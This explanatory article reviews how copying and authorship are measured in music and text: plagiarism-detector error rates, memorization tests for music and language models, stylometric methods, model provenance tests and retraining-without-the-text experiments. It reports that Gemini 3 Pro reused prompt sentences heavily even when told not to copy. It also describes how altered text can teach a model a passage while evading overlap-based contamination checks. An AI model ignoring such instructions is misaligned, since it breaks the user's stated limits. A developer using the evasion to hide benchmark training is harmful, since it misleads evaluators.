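Fourteen of the test's 20 flags were right, but nearly half of the pairs in the sample were infringing. If a music publisher applied the same test to 1,000 disputed pairs, of which 100 infringed, the test would flag about 78 of the infringing pairs and 245 of the others, so only about a quarter of the flags would be right. A flag has a likelihood ratio of just under 3, which is useful as one piece of evidence among several but far too weak to settle a case.

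### Problems with testing against verdicts

Even these error rates are probably too low, because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same cases on which they measured accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues applied the cut-offs from the 2018 and 2020 studies to their 40 cases, melodic identity matched 27 and 28 verdicts instead of 30. This check is not fully independent, because the earlier studies included some of the same cases. The rarity-weighted method's 18 out of 20 is also favored by selection, because it is the best result among eight similarity measures, each with its own best cut-off.

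The samples are also very small. With six false positives among 22 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 13% to 48%. In the example with 1,000 pairs, that would mean roughly 120 to 430 false accusations. The listeners' lead over melodic identity is not secure either, since it is only three cases out of 40. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) points out more generally that test sets drawn from court decisions are bound to be small, which makes it hard to know whether the results hold for other music.

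Even with a larger sample of verdicts, researchers would not know which songwriters had copied. A court may find no infringement because the defendant copied only unprotected material, or because the plaintiff could not show access. If an algorithm gives the two songs a high similarity score, it is counted as wrong even if the defendant did copy. Some verdicts are also doubtful. The jury decided against "Blurred Lines", but one of the three appeal judges dissented, and musicians and lawyers still argue about the outcome. The algorithm's score for the disputed phrase is almost exactly at the 44.6% cut-off, so it does little to resolve the disagreement.

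The cases that reach a verdict are also an unusual selection. People rarely sue over songs that sound nothing alike, and defendants usually settle when the copying is obvious, so most of the remaining cases involve pairs on which reasonable people disagree. In the 2020 study, listeners matched the courts on only 50–60% of the disputed pairs but were almost always right about songs that the researchers had paired at random. A false positive rate of 27% among disputed songs is therefore weak evidence of the rate in a search through a whole catalog. Most random pairs would be much easier to judge, although a large search involves far more of them.

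Researchers can avoid relying on the verdicts by making the copies themselves. For *MelodySim*, Lu, Geist and colleagues (2025) made three variations of each of 1,568 instrumental pieces, keeping the melody almost unchanged while altering the instruments, tempo and accompaniment. Researchers therefore know for certain which pieces derive from which. But the pairs that serve as non-copies come from unrelated songs, which are easy to tell apart. Measuring the risk of a false accusation would require pairs of similar melodies whose composers are known not to have copied.

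### Melodies over a shared backing track

One way to get such pairs would be to have many people write melodies over the same backing track. Even amateurs can do this quickly, according to *Neue Entwicklungen in der forensischen Musikpsychologie* ("new developments in forensic music psychology"; Frieler and Müllensiefen, 2020), which cites Frieler and Riedemann's *Is Independent Creation Likely to Happen in Pop Music?* (2011).

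An experiment that measured coincidence in this way would need many participants. If 15 people produced no close match to an existing song, the true rate could still be as high as about 18% per person. A match could also come from unconscious copying, and the organizers would have trouble establishing which songs each participant had heard. They could instead compare the participants' melodies with one another. People who worked separately cannot have copied each other, although two of them might have remembered the same song.

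A large catalog of melodies can contain many coincidental matches even when the number of possible melodies is far larger. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 billion different four-bar melodies and that songwriters choose among them at random. A new melody would have only about one chance in 1,000 of matching anything in a catalog of 100 million. But the catalog itself would contain about 50,000 matching pairs, because 100 million melodies form about five quadrillion pairs.

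A song's chords make some notes much more likely than others, as do the singer's range and the audience's taste for familiar tunes. Frieler and Müllensiefen report that pop melodies consist entirely of short snippets that also occur in many other songs, especially if one ignores rhythm. The huge number of possible melodies is therefore a poor guide to how often two songwriters will choose the same one. Melodies written over a shared backing track would be a better guide, because pop songwriters often start from the same chords.

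### Replication tests for music generators

The developer of a music generator can look up which songs it was trained on. Few take advantage of this, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), which names the open song generator YuE as an exception. In *YuE* (2025), the developers used software that recognizes cover versions to compare 1,200 generated songs with training songs. The highest similarities were well below those between known covers, and moderate compared with those between songs of the same genre. This is good evidence that YuE was not reproducing whole songs in that test. But the software compares entire songs, so it could easily miss a copied hook of a few bars.

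Other developers have found simple ways to allow for ordinary resemblance. *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition* (2026) compares the overlap between generated and training music with the overlap between held-out human pieces and the training music. The model cannot have copied the held-out pieces, so their overlap shows how much resemblance to expect without copying. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) treats a generated melody as memorized if it is extremely close to one training melody but clearly further from the second closest. This is a rough test of rarity, since a stock phrase would be close to many songs. It would miss a memorized melody if the training set contained two versions of it, such as an original and a cover.

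*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) provides some of the few error rates for detectors on actual generated music. The researchers, most of whom work at the Korean company Neutune, tested its music generator, MixAudio. It writes separate parts for one or more instruments in a single pass, imitating a short audio excerpt for each and usually fitting them to the rest of the arrangement. The researchers generated 994 parts, half using inputs from the model's training and half using unseen tracks. Four detectors searched the training set for the closest match to each part. Three of the researchers listened to all 171 parts that at least one detector had flagged, without knowing which detector had flagged them, and confirmed 32 as copies.

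The best detector, Neutune's own musicDNA, found 29 of the 32 confirmed copies. It also flagged 30 parts that the listeners rejected, so only 29 of its 59 flags were right. Those 30 mistakes were about 3% of the parts that were not confirmed copies. About half the flags were wrong despite this low false positive rate because copies made up only about 3% of everything tested.

CLAP, a general-purpose tool for comparing sounds, found only one of the 32 copies because it mainly responds to timbre, the characteristic sound of an instrument. Two older tests, which compare the units in which a generator encodes audio, did no better. One requires at least 80% of the coarsest units to match exactly. It flagged four parts, all of them unrelated to the supposed source. Developers have used such tests to report that their generators rarely copy, but these reports are weak evidence because the tests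 miss nearly every copy.

musicDNA's real miss rate may be worse than three in 32. The listeners never heard the parts that no detector flagged, and musicDNA had helped choose the ones they did hear. In 31 of the 32 confirmed cases, moreover, the training set contained a duplicate of the recording that supplied the excerpt. The model may simply have imitated the excerpt, as a language model can repeat text from its prompt. These cases are fair tests of whether a detector notices a match, but they do not show that the model had memorized anything.

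The remaining case is much better evidence of memorization. Kim and colleagues regenerated that part with eight different random seeds, and the match appeared every time. When they removed the surrounding arrangement from the input, the match appeared in none of eight attempts. The arrangement had acted as a cue for a part that the model had stored.

Copies are harder to detect when a generator has thoroughly reworked the music. *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem* (Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues, 2026) used three generators to remake excerpts from 70 real plagiarism disputes, then tested whether software could pick out the remakes from among pairs of unrelated excerpts. A simple limit on the distance between two excerpts caught 15% of the AI remakes, and 84% of the pairs it flagged were correct. A classifier trained on more detailed differences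 caught 56.5% of the AI remakes, with 75% of its flagged pairs correct, and 86.5% of the human examples.

About a third of the pairs in this benchmark were derivative, far more than a search of a music catalog would find. Across all categories, the classifier's results imply a false positive rate of about 6%. If only one pair in 100 were derivative, about nine flags in ten would be wrong. Random pairs might produce fewer errors, because the researchers deliberately made most of the unrelated pairs difficult. They recommend using the classifier to select cases for an expert to examine.

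An early version of the classifier also used five indicators of whether each excerpt contained usable vocals. These revealed how the excerpts had been made, and a classifier given only the indicators scored higher than the final model. The researchers noticed the problem and removed them. Otherwise, the classifier would have scored well by recognizing how the test was put together rather than by recognizing plagiarism.

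Finding the source of a copied melody is difficult even with a short list of candidates. *SSIMuse* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods on the melodies of the 18 infringing songs from the set of 40 court cases, with 39 candidate sources for each. The two best methods each identified nine sources correctly, which is far better than guessing but still wrong half the time.

### Rarity in text

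The same weighting makes sense for text. If an output and an older document share the phrase "at the end of the day", the match is almost no evidence of copying, but a shared six-word phrase that occurs in only one other document may be worth investigating. Frieler and Müllensiefen propose measuring a melody's individuality by its average information content, which is high when its parts are rare. The equivalent for a passage of text is the negative logarithm of its probability, according to a model that has not seen it. Fifty tokens that each have a probability of 0.9 carry about 8 bits in total, while 50 tokens that each have a probability of 0.5 carry 50 bits. A match on the second passage is therefore much harder to explain as a good guess.

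Counting how many documents contain a phrase is easier, but the count can mislead in both directions. A sentence may appear nowhere else on the web and still be easy to guess from the prompt, just as a melody is easier to guess from its chords. A Bible verse appears on thousands of pages, so it gets a low rarity weight, yet hardly anyone would compose it independently. That low weight is appropriate for identifying which page the model learned the verse from, but badly wrong for judging whether the model copied the verse at all.

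## Stylometry and the question of who wrote a text

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, relies mainly on very common words such as "the", "of" and "but", rather than on rare shared phrases, which may show that one text copied another. Writers need these function words on any topic and choose them mostly without thinking, so their frequencies are hard to disguise. In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used these frequencies to attribute the disputed *Federalist* papers to James Madison rather than Alexander Hamilton, who wrote "upon" far more often.

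Evidence of who wrote a text differs from evidence of copying. But researchers have tested authorship methods on thousands of pairs of texts by known authors, so estimates of the methods' error rates are much better than any available for songs.

### Burrows's Delta

The literary scholar John Burrows introduced a simple measure called Delta in 2002. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, describes it as the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of frequent words. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a word's frequency in one text differs from its average in a comparison set. For n words:

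Δ = (1/n) × Σ |z(disputed text) − z(candidate)|

Here is an invented example with three words and two candidates. The frequencies are per 1,000 words, with z-scores in parentheses.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 68 (+1.0) | 60 (0.0) | 68 (+1.0) |
| and | 30 | 5 | 25 (−1.0) | 24 (−1.2) | 29 (−0.2) |
| but | 5 | 1 | 6.5 (+1.5) | 6.2 (+1.2) | 4.3 (−0.7) |

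Candidate A's z-scores differ from those of the disputed text by 1.0, 0.2 and 0.3, for a Delta of 0.5. Candidate B's differ by 0, 0.8 and 2.2, for a Delta of 1.0, so A is the better match. Adding up the raw differences in frequency would have favored B, with a total of 6.2 against A's 9.3, because "the" is so common that it outweighs the other two words.

Real analyses compare the frequencies of a hundred or more words. Later work by Evert and colleagues, which Mikros summarizes, suggests that authors differ more in their overall pattern of overused and underused words than in how extreme any one frequency is.

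Delta always produces a closest candidate, even if the real author isn't on the list. A Delta of 0.5 also has no fixed meaning. To treat it as evidence, an investigator needs to know how often texts by different people come that close.

### LambdaG

Often there is only one suspect, and the question is whether that person wrote the text. *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for this called LambdaG.

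Their first concern was topic. Many authorship methods count short runs of characters, and these pick up subject matter as well as style. The four characters "f th", for example, occur in "if the" and "of the", but also in "grief therapy". A method that counts them could attribute a text to someone merely because both wrote about grief therapy. LambdaG avoids most of this by hiding the content words:

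1. Replace the content words in every text with their parts of speech, and keep the function words and punctuation. "Our meal started with a basket of freshly baked baguette and focaccia" becomes "Our NOUN started with a NOUN of ADVERB VERB NOUN and NOUN".
2. Build a grammar model from the candidate's known writing. This is a very simple language model that uses counts of word sequences to predict each token from up to nine tokens before it in the sentence.
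3. Draw the same number of sentences at random from other people's writing and build a grammar model from those. Repeat this until there are 100 such models.
4. For each token in the disputed text, compare its probability under the candidate's model with its probability under the others, and add up the results.

As a formula, with the average taken over the 100 reference models:

λ = Σ (over tokens) average of log [ P(token | candidate's model) / P(token | reference model) ]

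Suppose the candidate's model gives "up" a probability of 0.2 after "I VERB" and every reference model gives it 0.02. The ratio is 10, so with base-10 logarithms this token adds 1 to the score. A sequence that everyone uses, such as "of the", adds almost nothing. The calculation has the form of a likelihood ratio. An analyst can look up which phrases contributed most to the score.

Nini and colleagues think this works because people store frequent word sequences as habits, and these habits differ a little from person to person. One academic may always write "it is known that" where another writes "it is well established that". The theory is plausible, but the method's accuracy doesn't depend on it. Hiding the content words helped on all 12 collections of texts the researchers tried, though sometimes by less than one percentage point.

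### How often LambdaG is wrong

In each collection, half of the test pairs had the same author and half had different authors. A false positive is a pair by different authors that LambdaG attributes to the same author. The rates below cover nine of the collections and come from the published counts of right and wrong decisions.

| Texts | Average length of disputed text (tokens) | Topics within a pair | False positive rate | False negative rate |
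|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 167 | Related | 25% | 22% |
| TripAdvisor reviews | 252 | Related | 23% | 25% |
| IMDB film reviews | 366 | Mixed | 18% | 23% |
| Chat logs | 754 | Related | 4% | 4% |
| Amazon reviews | 868 | Mixed | 8% | 8% |
| Enron emails | 882 | Related | 6% | 13% |
| Reuters news | 942 | Mixed | 24% | 35% |
| Stack Exchange posts | 2,114 | Different for same-author pairs | 6% | 19% |
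| Computational linguistics papers | 2,492 | Related | 19% | 25% |

Some of these samples are small. The rate for Enron comes from three false positives among 48 pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%.

Short texts are difficult, but the kind of writing matters at least as much as the length. LambdaG did much better on 750 tokens of chat than on 2,500 tokens of academic prose, where convention leaves less room for personal habits. The academic papers were also hard because each author's two papers were at least eight years apart. Editors had often revised the Reuters articles, so some of the habits in them may not have been the reporter's.

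Even at the better error rates, a positive result is not enough to identify an author. For Amazon reviews, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 11. If 100 people are equally likely to have written a review and LambdaG gives a positive result for one of them, the chance that this person wrote it is only about 10%. A very high score on a particular text could be much stronger evidence than this average, provided the score accurately reflects the strength of the evidence.

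The Stack Exchange test was designed to catch methods that rely on topic. Same-author pairs combined a post from a statistics forum with one from a forum about academic life, while different-author pairs came from the statistics forum alone. A method that attributed posts to the same author whenever their topics matched would have been wrong every time. LUAR, a neural network that compares writing styles, was right on 95% of the chat logs when given the content words, but on only 61% of the Stack Exchange pairs. LambdaG was right on 87% of those pairs. The test had no version with the same writers and matching topics, so it does not show how much the change of topic reduced LambdaG's accuracy.

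The best result on Stack Exchange, 94%, came from a simpler method that learns from differences in word and character counts. This is suspicious because it was barely better than chance on Yelp and TripAdvisor. Its training pairs followed the same design as the test pairs, so it may have learned to attribute two posts to the same author when they came from different forums. The researchers had hidden the content words, but the forums could still differ in other ways.

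### Calibration and casework

LambdaG's raw scores greatly exaggerate the evidence because the method treats sentences as independent. If a writer begins ten sentences with a favorite phrase, it counts that habit ten times. The same kind of mistake was made in the Sally Clark trial, where the probability of one cot death was squared to get the probability of two. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, report a raw score of 3,322 for one pair of news texts. Their scale is logarithmic (base 10), so a score of 4 already means that the evidence is 10,000 times more probable if the candidate wrote the text than if someone else did.

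Calibration converts such scores into likelihood ratios that can be taken at face value. If a method is well calibrated, a ratio of 100 occurs 100 times as often for pairs by the same author as for pairs by different authors. Researchers usually fit a logistic regression, which shifts and rescales the scores using pairs whose authorship they know. They judge the result by the log-likelihood-ratio cost, an average penalty that is largest when a strong ratio favors the wrong answer. A perfect method scores 0, and a method that always gives a ratio of 1, which favors neither answer, scores 1.

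In Nini and colleagues' tests, the raw scores had costs between 1.6 and 18, so they were seriously misleading. Calibration lowered the costs to between 0.25 for the chat logs and 0.89 for the academic papers. At 0.89, the calibrated scores were close to useless, even though LambdaG classified 78% of the academic pairs correctly. Ideal calibration of the same scores would have given 0.64, so much of the problem was that the calibration carried over poorly from the training pairs to the test pairs.

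Barlow and colleagues tried two corrections that need no training pairs. The first divides the raw score by the square root of the number of tokens in the disputed text. The second multiplies the raw score by the share of tokens that occur only once, so a repetitive text gets a lower score. For a 900-token text with a raw score of 60, the first correction gives 60/30, or 2, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 100. If 45 of the tokens occur only once, the second gives 60 × 45/900, or 3, which corresponds to a ratio of 1,000.

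Across 15 collections, the correction for repetition did at least as well as logistic regression in about 45% of tests. It has no mathematical derivation, so it is not guaranteed to work on a new kind of text. Logistic regression can do poorly when training pairs are scarce. In some tests on emails and tweets with only 40 or 60 pairs, its ratios were worse than no evidence.

The same experiments show the effect of length more clearly, because the researchers took shorter and longer samples from the same collections. With 9,500 tokens of email on each side, the two corrections had costs of 0.04 and 0.05. With 500 tokens of a person's known tweets, the cost was at most 0.39. With 100 tokens of a person's known text messages, it was above 0.9 whichever method they used. LambdaG, at least, therefore needs much more than a few sentences.

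An expert who uses any of these methods in court needs more than the error rate from a published table. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* requires that the test reflect the conditions of the case and use data relevant to it. If the known writing consists of beauty-product reviews and the disputed text is a film review, the test pairs should have the same mismatch. The test texts should also be about as long as those in the case.

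The choice of comparison writers matters for the same reason. When Nini and colleagues used academic papers as the reference for chat logs, LambdaG's accuracy fell from 95.5% to a little under 70%. An older method, which compares a text with writing by "impostors", was 92% accurate on chat logs but only 54% accurate, almost chance, when the impostor texts were business emails or academic articles. A competent analyst wouldn't choose such a poor reference on purpose, but smaller mismatches are hard to avoid. For example, threatening letters are rare, so an expert may never find enough of them by comparable writers.

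Barlow and colleagues accept that an expert would still have to validate their corrections for each case. The corrections therefore remove the need for one set of texts with known authors, but validation still requires the other.

### Style and copying

Suppose a student hands in an essay that includes two pages copied from Virginia Woolf. A good authorship method might show that Woolf, not the student, wrote those pages, because a copied passage keeps its author's style. If the student instead writes a skillful parody of Woolf, the same method might also identify Woolf as the author, although the parody contains none of her sentences. A stylistic match can therefore suggest where to look for a source, but it cannot show that anyone copied from it.

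Copied text can also make an authorship method look more accurate than it is, because people reuse their own wording. Before running LambdaG on the Enron emails, Barlow and colleagues removed any email that shared ten or more consecutive tokens with another text. The cost after logistic regression was 0.52, worse than the 0.43 in the earlier study. This only weakly suggests that repeated passages had improved the earlier result, because they also cleaned the data in other ways and the test set was small.

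Forensic linguists look for long strings of identical words as evidence of copying. In the best-known argument for this method, the linguist Malcolm Coulthard says that writers make a new choice at almost every word, and that these choices quickly add up to a combination nobody else has used. On this view, even a string of ten words is likely to be unique unless it includes a quotation or a set phrase. If two supposedly independent texts share such a string, one was probably copied from the other, or both were copied from a third.

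Coulthard supported the argument by searching the web for longer and longer pieces of a disputed sentence, "I asked her if I could carry her bags". Many pages contained the first few words, but none contained all nine. The Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2 showed a similar decline for a language model, which often guessed the next token of an unseen passage but essentially never matched 50 tokens in a row.

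This is good evidence that long matches are rare, but it does not provide a false positive rate. Most sentences of that length are new to the web, whoever writes them. Two witnesses who saw a man offer to carry a woman's bags are much more likely to use the same nine words than two strangers writing about different things. A better test would collect independent accounts of the same event and record the longest string that any two of them share. For a disputed exam answer, the equivalent is to compare answers to the same question by people who could not have seen one another's work.

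Coulthard's reasoning also applies to authorship when the shared words are not next to each other. Mikros gives the example of the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, whose known writings shared 12 expressions with his manifesto, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably". Although each expression is common, the combination is much less common. The overlap came from Kaczynski's habitual vocabulary, not from copying.

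### Language models that imitate authors

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, showed that copying can easily pass for imitation on a measure of style. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. They then gave each of six language models three reviews by one person and asked it to review a different kind of product in the same style. A second version of the prompt also told the model not to copy any sentences or phrases. Using two sets of three reviews per person, they collected 2,400 imitations.

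The researchers measured style with LUAR, which represents each text as a list of numbers. Two real reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.37 apart. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the examples was below 0.265, the value that best separated the two groups. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 was next with 2.5%, and three of the other four models never succeeded.

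Gupta and Ishihara then checked whether the imitations reused the reviewers' wording. For each pair of sentences, they divided the number of three-word sequences found in both by the number found in either. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The sentences share five of their ten different three-word sequences, so their overlap is 0.5.

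People repeat themselves, so some overlap is normal. To measure how much, the researchers compared each reviewer's first three reviews with the other three. The closest pair of sentences had an overlap of 0.330 on average. The table gives the same measure for the models' reviews.

| Writer | Simple prompt | Prompt that forbids copying |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.917 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.294 | 0.095 |
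| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.288 | 0.280 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.226 | 0.269 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.218 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.146 | 0.159 |

Gemini's score is based only on the closest pair of sentences, so it does not mean that Gemini copied 90% of each review. But Gemini did copy a lot. With the simple prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched a sentence in the examples, or nearly four per review. By comparison, the reviewers repeated 58 sentences between their two sets, about one for every five reviews. Telling Gemini not to copy made little difference, whereas GPT-5.2 Pro and Grok reused much less when told not to.

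The reviewers' own overlap is a useful control because it separates an author's habitual wording from wording taken from particular reviews. However, the human comparison had three new reviews that could contain a close match, while each imitation was a single review, so the true difference between Gemini and the reviewers is probably larger than the measured difference.

Gupta and Ishihara call the examples "training texts" and describe Gemini's reuse of them as memorization, but the examples were in the prompt. The reuse is therefore copying from the prompt, and isn't evidence of what Gemini memorized during training. To test memorization, they would have had to prompt Gemini with a reviewer's name or a product description, without supplying the reviews.

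Gemini's low distances are also weak evidence that it had learned anyone's style. Gupta and Ishihara cite mixed results from other research on imitation. In one study, GPT-4o's imitations failed to fool established authorship methods, but in another, more deliberate attacks succeeded up to 78% of the time. The models in their own experiment date from around January 2026, and newer ones may be better at imitating style without copying.

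### Tracing text to a particular model

Most of the models in Gupta and Ishihara's experiment had recognizable styles. Software trained on the reviews correctly identified the writer, either one of the six models or a human, about 87% of the time. However, a similar style is poor evidence that one model derives from another, because both may have learned it from similar training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own modified copy.

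Their solution depends on the order of the training data. Suppose a developer releases a model and suspects that a company's chatbot runs on a modified copy. Models tend to memorize texts from late in training better than earlier ones, and a copy inherits this pattern. The developer measures the probability the chatbot assigns to each text in a large sample of the training data, then checks whether later texts tend to have higher probabilities. An unrelated chatbot may have trained on the same texts, but its probabilities should not tend to be higher for those that came late in the developer's run.

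The test is reliable because developers usually shuffle their training data. Suppose the developer compares the real order with 999 other random orders of the same texts. If the chatbot has no connection to the developer's training run, the real order is one of 1,000 equally likely orders and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting the chatbot's probabilities best. If it does fit best, the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme when there is no connection, is 0.001. This holds for any texts, however predictable, and however many of them the chatbot also trained on.

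In practice nobody has to generate the other orders, because statisticians know how much a rank correlation varies by chance. With enough texts, even a tiny correlation can be convincing. A correlation of 0.01 would be indistinguishable from chance among 1,000 texts, but among a million it is ten standard errors from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues can also subtract the probabilities that an unrelated model gives to the same texts, which removes some of the noise from texts that are easy for any model to predict.

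They tried the test on more than 40 modified versions of Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. As a check, they compared two versions of Pythia that had trained on similar data in different orders, and found almost no correlation.

The test is harder when the developer has only some text, such as the posts of a suspected bot, and cannot question the model that wrote it. Kuditipudi and colleagues offer two methods:

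- The cheaper one divides the training data into consecutive blocks and counts how many word sequences the suspect text shares with each. More matches with later blocks suggest that the text came from the developer's model. This takes several hundred thousand tokens, because a model rarely repeats its training data word for word.
- The other repeats the last part of training, perhaps 1% of it, several times with the data in a new order each time. If the suspect text is more probable under the original model than under these near-identical copies, it probably came from the original or a derivative. A few hundred tokens can be enough, but the developer has to pay for the extra training, and an exact p-value would require many more copies.

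A low p-value makes coincidence a poor explanation, but it does not prove that the company took the model's weights. If the developer has published the data in their original order, someone could train a new model on the same sequence and produce a similar correlation.

Tests for benchmark contamination apply the same idea to the order of a benchmark's questions. Human authorship has no equivalent, because nobody chose at random which books a novelist read. An investigator who suspects a novelist of copying has to estimate the false positive rate from other writers, and can never be sure that they are comparable.

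## Retraining a model without the text

Researchers can test whether a language model copied a disputed text by training one model on a collection that includes the text and another on the same collection without it, then comparing how readily each produces it. If only the first model readily produces the text, it learned the words from that text. If both do, the words came from somewhere else or were easy to guess. The equivalent experiment is impossible with a person, so nobody can find out what George Harrison would have written if he had never heard "He's So Fine".

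### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this experiment into a score. They gave a model the real text up to each point and checked whether its most likely next token was correct. The share of correct tokens is the model's accuracy on that text. Counterfactual memorization is the difference between two averages:

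mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Here is an invented example with eight models, four of which trained on each text:

| Text | Accuracy of models trained with it (%) | Accuracy of models trained without it (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news report | 78, 82, 75, 81 | 41, 46, 40, 45 | 0.36 |
| Bible verse | 99, 98, 99, 100 | 98, 99, 97, 98 | 0.01 |
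| Numbered list | 96, 97, 95, 96 | 95, 96, 97, 96 | 0.00 |
| Garbled table | 22, 19, 21, 22 | 18, 20, 21, 17 | 0.02 |

Only the news report has a high score. The verse scores close to zero because the models trained without this copy learned it from other copies. The list also scores close to zero, because a model can produce it without having seen any copy. The garbled table scores low because none of the models learned it. A low score is therefore not enough to show that a model produced a text independently.

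With only one model of each kind, the score for the news report could have been anywhere from 0.29 to 0.42. Real training runs also vary by chance, and Zhang and colleagues considered a single pair of models too noisy to measure the effect of one document. They instead trained 400 small models on each of three text collections. Each model had about 112 million parameters (learned numbers) and was trained on a random quarter of about two million documents. For any document, about 100 models had trained on it and 300 had not, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document in the collection.

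In a collection of news articles, 85% of documents never scored above 0.2. A report about a suspended student scored 0.28, and one printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65. Automated reports about stock options scored only about 0.04, because the collection contained many nearly identical ones. Among the roughly 38,000 articles with at least one near-duplicate, the score tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). Tests that count exact reproductions show the opposite pattern, because models reproduce heavily repeated text more often.

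The same models can also help identify a source. Zhang and colleagues measured how much training on one document improved accuracy on another, which they call counterfactual influence. Training on one website's copy of a news agency story about Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on another website's nearly identical version by 0.12. When many training documents share a template, each has only a small influence, so the method can't single one out.

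### Deleting what a model could complete

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether retraining a model without a text stops it from producing that text. They first trained models of four sizes, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the 50-token sequence if the model reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly under greedy decoding. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 sequences this way.

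Next, they deleted all these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. In the mildest version, they deleted only exact copies of the full 50 tokens. In stricter versions, they deleted any 50-token passage that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the sequences. The results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model were:

| Deleted passages | Share of training text deleted | Sequences still completed |
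|---|---|---|
| Exact 50-token copies | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| Any that share 20 consecutive tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Any that share 10 consecutive tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Any that share 5 consecutive tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

The new model therefore still produced about 60,000 sequences after every exact copy of them had been deleted from its training data. One was the start of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The training data still contained versions with different capitalization, a missing comma or a few words left out, so the new model could learn the text from those.

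Other deleted texts that the retrained model could still complete came from templates. Many pages on one website begin with a title, followed by "a selection of articles related to" that title. A model that has learned the template from other pages can complete a deleted page without having seen it, by copying the template and inserting the title from the prompt in the right places.

The sequences that survived the strictest filter were mostly patterns, such as the letters of the alphabet or the ten times table. One random example was a list of American presidents with their terms of office. Those names and dates don't follow a pattern, so the model presumably learned them from other documents that passed the filter. Liu and colleagues found no case of what they call creative generalization, in which a model produces deleted text without having similar text or a recognizable pattern to work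 from.

That conclusion is plausible, but the direct evidence for near-duplicates is thin. Searching the whole training set for approximate matches took so much computation that the researchers did it for only six surviving sequences. All six had near-duplicates, but with so small a sample, the true share could still be as low as about 60%. They also used three rough tests for patterns: whether GPT-2 XL completed the same sequence, whether a model trained on separate data did, and how Gemini 1.5 Pro classified the text. All three indicated that patterns made up a larger share of the sequences that survived stricter filters.

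The 40% figure is also specific to this experiment. The beginnings of web pages contain a lot of boilerplate, and a 25-token completion is short enough for a model to guess fairly often. Deletion may not have caused all the failures among the other 60%, either. Two models trained on identical data would probably complete slightly different sets of sequences, and training a second model on the unfiltered data would show how many failures to expect from that variation alone.

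In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-deletion experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 210 billion tokens. Their model still completed 74.4% of 1,000 deleted sequences. A training set six times as large may have contained more near-duplicates, but the model and data also differed, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The replication shows that the effect is not limited to one training set.

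### What counts as training text?

Developers usually decide whether a text was in the training data by looking for overlap. Llama 3's developers looked for eight matching tokens in a row, and GPT-4's looked for 50 matching characters. Liu and colleagues argue that no such rule is adequate, because requiring a long match misses near-duplicates and accepting a short one includes a lot of unrelated text.

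They also showed that someone can evade these rules deliberately. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a *New York Times* article, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. They replaced tokens at regular or random positions in some versions and randomly switched letters between upper and lower case in others, which changes how the software divides words into tokens. They then briefly trained existing models on the altered versions. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete one text exactly from versions in which half the tokens were random. Training on separate 25-token chunks of a text mostly failed to teach models to complete it.

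Those models copied the text, even though an overlap search of their extra training data would have found nothing. A dishonest developer could use the same method to train on benchmark questions without leaving any overlap to report.

In the conference slides *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) imagines a writer named Paul who suspects that a developer trained a model on his article. A court orders the developer to hand over its data, and Paul receives ten trillion tokens. He can search for his exact sentences, but he also has to decide whether a paraphrase or a Chinese translation counts as his article.

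Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates should count. They treat a sequence as a member of the training data if the data contain any sequence within a chosen distance of it, such as a set number of token changes. By this definition, the model that completed the Sixth Amendment had trained on it, and the completion is evidence of memorization. They object that Liu and colleagues counted such sequences as non-members and so made exact completion look like weaker evidence than it is.

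The two sides disagree more about the definition of membership than about the facts. Liu and colleagues themselves describe many of the surviving sequences as de facto members, and an early draft reproduced in Liu's slides calls completion strong evidence of membership. The broader definition is better for deciding whether a model copied, because leaving a comma out of a quotation doesn't make it independent writing.

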